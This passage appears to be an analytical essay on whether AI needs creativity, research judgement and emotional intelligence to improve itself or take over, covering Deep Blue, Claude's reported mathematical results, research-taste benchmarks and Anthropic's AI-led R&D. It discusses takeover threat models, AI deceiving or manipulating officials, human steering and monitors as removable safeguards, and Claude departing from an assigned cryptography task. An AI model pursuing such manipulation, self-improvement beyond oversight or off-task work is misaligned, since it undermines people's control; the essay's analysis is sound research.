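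A commenter on Boden's essay in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), evidently the computer scientist Alan Bundy, makes a better version of the complaint, using rugby as an example. Players explore the game within its rules, while the sport's governing board changes the rules to make the game safer or more exciting. But the board is exploring too, in a larger space of possible rules. When a program transforms a style, a human programmer has usually already done the hard part by building the larger space. So for any impressive result from a machine, we can check who decided what kinds of answer to consider.

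### Deep Blue and the human-looking move

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, reply that a machine can get creative results without working the way humans do. They use chess as an example in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from If Anyone Builds It. In 1989 an interviewer asked the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whether a computer would ever hold his title. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said no program would ever surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination.

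On 10 February 1996, in the first game of a match against Garry Kasparov, IBM's Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. Kasparov called it a "wonderful and extremely human move", one he might have made himself to do long-term damage to his opponent's pawns. He had thought computers could not see such consequences. Deep Blue had no feeling for pawn structure, and its method of scoring a position was fairly crude. But it examined so many positions (about 200 million a second by the usual account, though Yudkowsky and Soares say two billion) that its choice of moves reflected the long-term consequences anyway. It won that game, lost the 1996 match and won the rematch in 1997.

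Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that no chess moves require a spark of inspiration to find. A brilliant sacrifice is brilliant because it wins, so a machine that searches for winning moves will find it. People sometimes search this way too. A reader of Boden's essay gives the example of Thomas Edison, whose team tried one material after another until they found one that worked as a light bulb filament.

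Kasparov was partly right, however. After losing the first game in 1996, he avoided giving the computer anything definite to calculate towards, and found that it then played without a plan. This weakness mattered until IBM improved the computer enough to make up for it. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that today's best chess programs combine search with a neural network that evaluates positions without looking ahead, and that they play worse without the network. The network does a similar job to human intuition, though it is not the same thing.

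This matters more outside chess. With 30 possible moves at each turn, looking ten turns ahead means about 590 trillion lines of play, which a fast computer can handle because it can safely ignore most of them. A mathematical proof with 1,000 steps and 30 options at each step could go in about 10^1477 ways. No computer will ever search more than a tiny fraction of these, so it needs some way to choose where to look. Chess also has a fixed list of legal moves and an agreed definition of winning, whereas an open problem may require a concept that nobody has thought of. Deep Blue shows that a machine can replace intuition with calculation when there is little enough to calculate. Harder problems also require good guesses, and Deep Blue's success doesn't show whether machines will be able to make them.

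### From Go to open problems

Go has far more possible moves than chess, so Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to choose which ones to consider. In March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, AlphaGo startled the commentators with move 37. DeepMind's network for predicting human play estimated the chance of a person choosing that move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game and took the match 4–1. It had learned first from human games and then by playing against itself, and the self-play led it to moves that people would be unlikely to make.

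Marks denies that AlphaGo's move was creative, because DeepMind's engineers had trained the program to play Go "and that's what it did". He adds that it could not play canasta or explain the rules of Go. This shows that AlphaGo was narrow, but a program may be creative at one task without having other abilities. In Boden's terms the move was exploration, because it obeyed the rules of Go, though it broke with a human style of play.

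AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, has a language model write programs, scores what they produce and builds on the best. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by May 2025 a team of mathematicians had tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a team member, thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results with a few months' work. The system was good at exploring problems for which people had supplied a way to score solutions.

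By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were solving problems on which experts had made little progress for decades. Two of these were 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, which takes about n² steps with the textbook method. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, which takes about n³. Computer scientists had built a theory on the assumption that neither exponent could be lowered. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, which refuted the assumption for both problems. The new methods have no practical benefit yet. Even for a billion numbers, the smaller 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, and the paper says that the constant factors left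 out of these step counts are enormous.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research version of Claude to check and improve some cryptographic schemes whose security relied on a related problem being hard. Claude instead developed an algorithm that undermined that assumption. It produced 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in the session without any human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended the result, and worked out many of its consequences.

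The algorithm multiplies two tables of numbers when only a small share of the entries in the answer are needed. In 1982 Don Coppersmith published a method that splits the multiplication repeatedly, like a branching tree, until only simple multiplications remain at the tips. Claude's algorithm visits only the tips that the needed entries require. This saves work because of special features of an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. It was not obvious that the saving would be large, because the needed entries might together have required nearly all the tips. Other researchers had already shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into a problem of this type, though they did so to argue that the problem was hard.

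All the ingredients were therefore decades old or well known to specialists, and the result looks like combination and exploration. But specialists had not managed it, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. The result also counts against Marks's claim that a program can write a better program only if a programmer tells it what to do. An algorithm is the design of a program, and Claude found one that is better in theory than any that people had found, without being told to look for it.

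### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. It concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove it but had made unexpected progress on a related question. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and a more general version of it.

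Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how the mathematician, Alpöge, and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous statement in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov had used a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says it "far outpaced" him near the end. He also admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them might make no sense.

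By Bundy's standard, Alpöge did much of the hard part, because he chose the kind of proof to look for. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, takes a similar view. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he compares the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The 3SUM result is therefore better evidence of what a machine can do alone, although the Riemann hypothesis is much more famous.

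It is harder to say what kind of creativity the proof contains, because nobody yet understands it properly. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and two independent groups confirmed within a day that it was correct. Another team has since compressed it to about 76,000 lines, according to *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026). Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it.

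Mathematicians had expected that any proof would need something new. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao as saying in March 2026 that a proof would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. In Boden's terms, the first would be transformation and the second combination. A third possibility is that existing methods went further than anyone had realised.

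In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says an OpenAI model's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many ideas that people had toyed with but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. At first glance, he thinks the new proof has "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of it is deep new theory and how much uses existing techniques. Mathematicians value such theory because it explains why a result is true, which is close to what Deutsch means by creativity. The new proof is therefore not yet evidence for or against Deutsch's version of the objection.

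### The disputed discovery in biology

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had taken the first steps of a biological discovery on its own. Scientists had asked it to search DNA databases for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN story from October, 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, collected 3,500 of the enzymes and picked the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The arrangement, whose function nobody knew, resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing method.

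Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as his unpublished work. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times, reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and later shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests.

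Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that are new in history. If Claude found the pattern without help from Mestre's work, it was creative in the first sense, even though he had already found it. His priority affects who deserves credit, but not what the model can do. The episode would show much less if information about his findings had reached the model, or if its users had pointed it towards them. That information could have come from user conversations or from a 2023 patent filing that covers the enzymes and lists Mestre as a co-inventor. Patent applications normally become public after 18 months.

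Even by Anthropic's account, people chose the type of enzyme and supplied five examples. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, says AI is good at finding needles in haystacks but not at the "imaginative breakthrough". That seems a fair description of this case. But Gustavo Sudre of King's College London points out that the agents had to decide for themselves what was interesting in the data, which is more than scientists usually ask of software.

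### Comparing ideas in experiments

Famous successes are a biased sample, because companies rarely announce the problems their models made no progress on. Controlled studies avoid this bias. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers. Some wrote research proposals, and others rated these alongside a language model's proposals without knowing which were which. The raters judged the model's ideas more novel on average, though perhaps slightly less feasible.

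In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three authors had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned proposals. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. When reviewers rated the finished projects, scores for the AI's ideas had fallen much more than scores for the human ideas, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures. Creativity requires value as well as novelty, and these models seem to have been better at producing ideas that sounded original than ideas that worked.

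*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2026) compared models with about 100,000 people on a test of listing words that are as different from one another as possible. GPT-4 beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people did better on average than any of the models. The test measures only a small part of creativity, and it doesn't measure whether an idea is useful.

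All these studies used models that are now at least two generations old, and none of those models could have refuted the 3SUM hypothesis, so the studies are poor evidence about what AI can do in late 2026. The gap between how promising an idea looks and how well it works may have persisted, though, because better models do not automatically remove the need to test ideas. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can reject a bad idea within minutes, but in most other fields someone has to try the idea out.

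### How much creativity would a takeover require?

Computers can now be creative, judged by performance. They have combined ideas and explored possibilities well enough to beat experts at problems the experts cared about. Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything still holds as a point about credit, since people built the machines, trained them on human work and usually chose the problems. But who deserves the credit for a machine's abilities doesn't affect how dangerous those abilities are.

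Deutsch's objection holds up better. No machine has clearly produced a deep new explanation of the kind he has in mind, although the Riemann proof may turn out to contain one. But this is reassuring only if a takeover would require such explanations, which seems doubtful. People have often seized power with familiar methods, and Boden's remark about Mozart suggests that even the greatest innovators achieve a lot by exploration. It is less clear whether AI could keep improving itself without such explanations. Better versions of existing designs may be enough for a long time, or progress may stall until someone has an idea as radical as Kekulé's ring. In that case, a machine limited to combining and exploring would depend on people to come up with the idea.

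A more practical doubt is whether machines can be creative outside fields such as maths and coding. Understanding AI suggests that the ability to solve the hardest problems in mathematics may not extend far beyond such abstract fields, so the same model might struggle to plan a wedding. Boden observed that values are hard to state clearly enough for a program to apply them, except in some scientific fields. The record since then fits this well, as the best results have come where a machine could easily check its own guesses. A machine trying to break into a computer could do this too, because each attempt either works or fails, usually at once. A machine planning to win over a government could invent a thousand schemes in an hour, but it would have no equivalent of Lean for checking which one would work, and trying out a bad one might expose it.

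## Does self-improvement need human judgement?

A machine with a thousand untested schemes has to judge which are any good. AI research poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because a lab always has more ideas than it has the computing power to test, so somebody has to choose which to test. If machines can't choose well, they will keep depending on people to improve them, however inventive they become.

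### Reckoning without judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that computers have no judgement. They do only "reckoning", his term for both ordinary calculation and the pattern-finding of neural networks. Someone with judgement, in his sense, knows that their picture of the world may be wrong, cares whether it is and takes responsibility for getting it right. Smith drew on the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn".

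Smith did not rule out a future machine with judgement, but he thought no existing or proposed method would lead to one. He admired what reckoning could do, though he worried that people would rely on it for decisions that require judgement, or start to treat their own judgement as a kind of reckoning.

Most of this concerns judgement in the inner sense. A program that reads X-rays does not care whether the patient lives, but it may still be right more often than a doctor who does. Smith's account also suggests that a system with no commitment to the world might perform worse in some cases, because it might accept an answer that fits its data but makes no sense. A responsible thinker would stop and check, as Reed Essick did with the discarded gravitational-wave signal.

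### Knowledge that nobody can write down

In *Turing's Mistake*, the computer scientist Peter Denning argues that machines lack tacit knowledge, which he considers more basic than commitment. People have a great deal of this knowledge and use it all the time, but cannot fully put it into words. SciTechDaily lists the five kinds that Denning thinks machine learning cannot capture: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, practical skills, and the shared background of a culture. Computers can work only with what someone has encoded, and Denning thinks nobody can encode tacit knowledge because nobody knows how the human body holds it.

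Denning's main evidence on common sense is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down everyday facts for computers. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, and programs that used them still lacked the common sense to be experts. Denning's example of practical skill is a violinist who plays beautifully but cannot describe to a pupil how to do it.

The usual reply is that modern systems can learn a skill without a description of it. Nobody can state a rule that reliably separates photographs of cats from photographs of small dogs, but a neural network can learn the difference from labelled examples without its engineers needing to know how it does so. Cyc's failure is good evidence that people cannot write common sense down as a list of facts, but language models did not learn from such a list. The violinist's pupil learns by listening, trying and accepting correction,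 so the example shows only that one person cannot pass the skill to another in words.

Denning partly accepts this. He grants that neural networks may develop their own tacit knowledge, though he thinks people will never be able to read it, just as machines can't read ours. That concedes most of what matters for the performance sense, since a system may still be able to do the same tasks using knowledge people can't read.

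The reply has limits, however, because learning from examples requires examples, or at least some way of scoring attempts. There are billions of photographs of cats and dogs, but few records of someone rightly abandoning a research programme after two bad years, and nobody knows what would have happened if they had carried on. A network can also reproduce the examples without learning what made them good, and then fail when circumstances change. Denning stresses that the meaning of a remark depends on its context, which depends on earlier contexts, apparently without end. This is close to the frame problem, which is how a reasoner picks out what is relevant without examining everything. The reply also doesn't address Smith's argument, because a system could acquire every human skill and still not care about anything.

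A February 2026 article in The Conversation raised a related objection, that human intelligence is social and embodied while AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate. The claim about cooperation was soon out of date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment, published that April, in which AI agents worked in parallel on a research problem and shared their findings with one another.

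Denning thinks poor judgement makes a powerful machine more dangerous. He expects networks of AI agents to become capable of causing severe problems without reaching human-level general intelligence, and he considers this a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines. Part of his reason is that a machine without human understanding may miss the unstated context of an instruction and do something its user never wanted.

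### Research taste

Self-improvement would use the kind of judgement that researchers call taste, which *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. An AI could presumably design a better AI without social judgement, such as knowing when to tease someone.

*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides taste into two parts. Strategic taste is choosing what to work on, which includes noticing that an odd result deserves investigation and knowing which problems matter. Tactical taste is choosing how to work on it, by designing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses and working out what the results mean. Researchers have found tactical taste much easier to measure, because they can give people and machines the same problem and see who gets further.

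Taste matters because it could be one of the bottlenecks that Thorstad discusses. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of which people spend on judgement. If machines do the other 80 days' work 100 times faster, that part takes 0.8 of a day. The project now takes 20.8 days, so it is only 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast machines would make it only five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. The result depends mostly on how much of the work stays human:

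| Share of time that stays human | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times faster | Limit if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 5% | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 50.3 times | 100 times |

Running many projects at once does not avoid the limit, because each still takes 20 days of somebody's time. The human share may grow, because machines that run more experiments produce more results for people to assess. Anthropic expects human review to slow AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. But people may judge faster with a machine's help. If they needed ten days instead of 20, the same project would be 9.3 times faster.

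Anthropic argues that progress would accelerate even if Claude never acquired good taste. It estimates that setting research directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work, and the table shows that a 5% human share would still allow a speed-up of almost 17 times. That would be an enormous change, but a fixed human share would also limit the speed-up, and the growth model's accelerating doublings require the researchers to keep getting faster. An intelligence explosion therefore seems to need machines that can also do the judging.

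### Twenty-four experts and eight problems

Jaffe and Sherburn set out to measure tactical taste separately from programming skill. They wrote eight new AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences, and kept the details secret so that no model could have seen them in training. The model being tested described an experiment in words. A second AI model, the same in every run, then wrote the code, ran it on a single powerful chip and reported the results. The tested model then decided what to try next, and continued until it had used 40 hours of the chip's time or 120 hours had passed.

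The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with the same AI programmer, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with only the best attempt.

They measured taste by how little computing a researcher needs. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach some score and a model needs 20, the model has twice the expert's taste. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had 2.3 times the experts' taste, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. That figure comes from seven tasks, because the model refused to do the eighth. The comparison somewhat favors the experts, since it sets a model's average over repeated runs against the best human attempt. The models' efficiency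 doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

Recent models get to a good answer much more quickly than earlier ones, but the quality of the models' final results has improved steadily, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of a recent acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had an AI model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by how far each departed from published methods. Some only tuned a known recipe, and others combined or modified known parts. None contained a structural component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so this isn't good evidence that machines lack a creativity that humans have. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known parts, 20% tuned a recipe and 8% modified a part. People seem to do most of this kind of research without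 inventing anything, much as Boden said of artists and scientists in general.

The experts were better at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied by chance between runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Smith might have predicted this, since the model accepted a number without testing whether it reflected anything real.

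But more time to think may help correct this lapse. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle. It often began to write down numerical predictions before seeing the results, and to list the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. Supervisors try to teach research students both habits. The model's measured taste rose by a factor of 1.38, although the uncertainty is large enough that the true effect could be zero.

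### What happens without a score?

Every task in *TasteVal* came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. To see how much this mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times, and an earlier model, Opus 4.5, fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The experts could see their scores, so the comparison is unfair to the models, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. Still, a halving is roughly what one would expect if the models relied on the score to correct their guesses.

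In almost every run, the models made their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Deciding what to measure also takes judgement, and the newer model seems to have been better at it.

Another test uses expert opinion instead of a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that a human expert would agree 77% of the time.

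The gap is evidence, though not very strong evidence, that people are still better at choosing what to work on. The experts agreed with one another very little at first. Baig and colleagues reached 77% only after the researchers had discussed their disagreements, and by keeping only the labels in which they expressed strong confidence. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. Si, Yang and Hashimoto's study of AI-generated research ideas found that expert ratings of a proposal can be a poor guide to how the finished project turns out.

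Anthropic tried a test closer to daily work. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher's choice or the model's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the 64% does not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The increase is more useful as a measure of how quickly the models improved, provided that the judge did not favour answers that resembled its own.

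In the experiment with parallel agents, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

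Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might advance. The model's estimate of the chance of a runaway acceleration from improved taste alone rose from 51% to 88%. But this assumes that the recent trend continues, and that strategic taste (skill at choosing problems), which they did not measure, improves as quickly as tactical taste (skill at designing experiments).

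They also tried Tom Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of when AI progress would sustain itself. The model's most important unknown is the return to better researchers. If AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people, progress sustains itself over most of the plausible range for that return. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the spending. Like the table above, this suggests that automating the last part of the work may matter more than automating all the earlier parts.

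### How much of the research does AI do now?

Test results do not show how AI companies divide work between people and AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. AI "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3 it does large parts of the task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area had reached AL5.

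Anthropic produced these figures by having its own models rate the company's work records, such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large for this method alone to explain, but the exact figures are less reliable. They also don't measure judgement directly. At AL4 a person still decides what to ask for, while at AL5 the system would identify the problem itself.

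An outside group, METR, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that an index of the abilities of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that a faster increase in computing power was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But AI had helped mainly as an assistant, with people in control of the research. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, Luisa Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, although Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number from the public version. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

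Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were accurate, and a little over half of the work became 12 times faster while the rest stayed the same, Amdahl's law implies that overall speed would double. This comparison is rough, because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them and an index of model abilities doesn't measure research output. But it shows how a large gain at some tasks could produce a much smaller one overall.

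The unchanged part could be time spent waiting for experiments to finish rather than judgement. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to prevent further progress, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

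Google DeepMind's account has been less consistent. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited the unusually strong results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. Yet on 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

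The two statements can both be true. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), Kavukcuoglu was speaking about AI that helps researchers design and debug new models, and did not claim that the process runs by itself. AI could do that while a person was still involved in 88% of code changes. The faster release schedule he mentioned is weak evidence, because a company can release models faster without doing research faster. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November. The October report is the better guide to the situation in the autumn because it gave figures and the interview, as reported, did not, though the lab may have sped up since.

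### Mistakes on easy questions

Machines could have excellent taste on average and still need supervision because they sometimes fail at simple things. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests for such failures with 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had already got wrong. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question.

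Small error rates compound over a long project. If a project has 50 steps, each with a 97% chance of being right, and nothing catches the mistakes, the chance that every step is right is only 22%. Working AI systems do better than this because they can test their code and repeat failed steps, but that requires something to test against, and a bad choice of research problem may produce no error message.

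However, 73% of the wrong answers came from mistakes in visual perception, such as misreading a picture, so the exam is not mainly a test of judgement. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that models had previously got wrong, so the failure rate on ordinary easy questions is presumably lower. The results are a good reason to have someone check a machine's work, but they are weak evidence that machines are bad at choosing what to work on.

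### Do people steer because they have to?

People chose the problem in all these cases, and in most they also decided what counted as success. Within those limits, the best models now show judgement in the performance sense, at least when they can check their progress quickly. They are worse at telling a real improvement from noise, and nobody has shown that they can set a research agenda as well as an experienced scientist. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the company was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement (Hindustan Times, *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*).

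Self-improvement may need less strategic taste than other research because the main goal is already given. A machine told to build a better AI does not have to decide whether AI is worth studying, but it must still choose among hundreds of smaller problems and decide what "better" means where the usual tests are misleading. Anthropic thinks that breakthroughs come years apart and that most progress in between consists of making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, fairly ordinary taste might be enough for much of the process. Anthropic also accepts that more computing and data may not be able to produce the judgement of a great researcher, and that getting past this limit might take a new idea.

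Companies also keep people in charge as a precaution. Faisal reports that Google intends never to drop human oversight completely. Some of the 88% of code changes that involved a person may therefore reflect company rules rather than a need for human judgement. People can also end up checking little of the work. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors checked every action and passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to people.

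Whether machines can choose research directions themselves affects the risk of a takeover. If they can't, people can halt self-improvement by refusing to choose for them. If they can, and people steer only because a company has decided that they should, the company could remove that safeguard under pressure from a competitor.

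## Does a takeover need emotional intelligence?

Any plan to win over a government must take account of what the people in it want and fear. An AI that acts through people must persuade, recruit or deceive them, unless it finds a way around persuasion. A lack of emotional intelligence is most likely to hold an AI back in these tasks, if it does at all.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that an AI would not need an army of robots, because the most damaging people in history were not the strongest. He says Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained control of large parts of the world by using words to get millions of others to fight for them. Ord is right that they didn't need physical strength, but that doesn't show that words were enough. All three led organisations that could punish anyone they failed to persuade, and many equally gifted speakers never gained power.

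Social skill comes from the brain, as skill at chess does, so a machine might learn it too. In *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky makes fun of the idea that some people succeed through charm and not intelligence, saying that people talk as if charisma came from the kidneys. The point about the brain is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence means only book-learning, but it doesn't show whether a machine that gets better at mathematics will also get better with people.

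### Four abilities and how to test them

The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer made emotional intelligence a subject of research in 1990, and by 1997 they had divided it into the abilities to perceive, use, understand and manage emotions. Using emotions means letting them help with thinking, as when someone proofreads in a low mood because it makes them pickier. Understanding emotions includes knowing how they change, such as how irritation can grow into rage.

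If emotional intelligence is a set of abilities, psychologists can test it with questions that have better and worse answers, instead of asking people how sensitive they think they are. The best-known test, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, includes photographs of faces and asks how much of each emotion they express. Deciding which answers are right is hard. The test's designers used either the answers that most people gave or those that most emotion researchers gave. With the first method, someone who noticed slight fear in a face that everyone else had missed would lose marks.

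A machine that felt nothing would lack the part of emotional intelligence that involves using and managing one's own moods, even if it scored well on tests. But a manipulator mostly needs to perceive, understand and manage other people's emotions.

### Reading emotions without sharing them

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing some of that feeling. Most people have both, but people with psychopathy can understand what others feel while sharing little of it. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose symptoms include callousness, deceit and a lack of remorse.

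In 1996 James Blair and his colleagues gave prisoners stories in which characters said things they did not literally mean, and asked why. Psychopathic prisoners did about as well as other prisoners. The following year Blair's group measured how much prisoners sweated while looking at pictures. The psychopathic prisoners sweated less than the others when they saw people in distress, but about as much when they saw something threatening. So they could work out what other people were thinking, but other people's suffering affected them less.

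Recognising emotions is not completely separate from sharing them. In 2012, Amy Dawel and colleagues pooled the results of many studies and found that psychopathic people were somewhat worse than others at recognising emotions in faces and voices, including fear and sadness. Perhaps sharing a feeling helps people to recognise it. But studies of prisoners leave out psychopaths who were never caught, and those psychopaths may be better at reading people.

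Manipulation needs only cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what someone feels. A swindler doesn't have to share the victim's feelings, and pity for a lonely widower might even make the swindler give up the scam. Real warmth might help a swindler seem sincere, especially face to face, but it helps much less in a text message.

### Language models take the tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five standard tests based on short descriptions of emotional situations. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to pick the emotion Alfonso is most likely to feel, which is relief. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

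The last column of the table gives Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in units of the typical spread of scores. Psychologists usually count 0.8 as large.

| Test | What the test-taker has to choose | People (number tested) | Models | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | What someone in a bad situation should do | 52% (112) | 78% | 4.1 |
| STEU | What someone feels, or what caused the feeling | 60% (200) | 78% | 1.5 |
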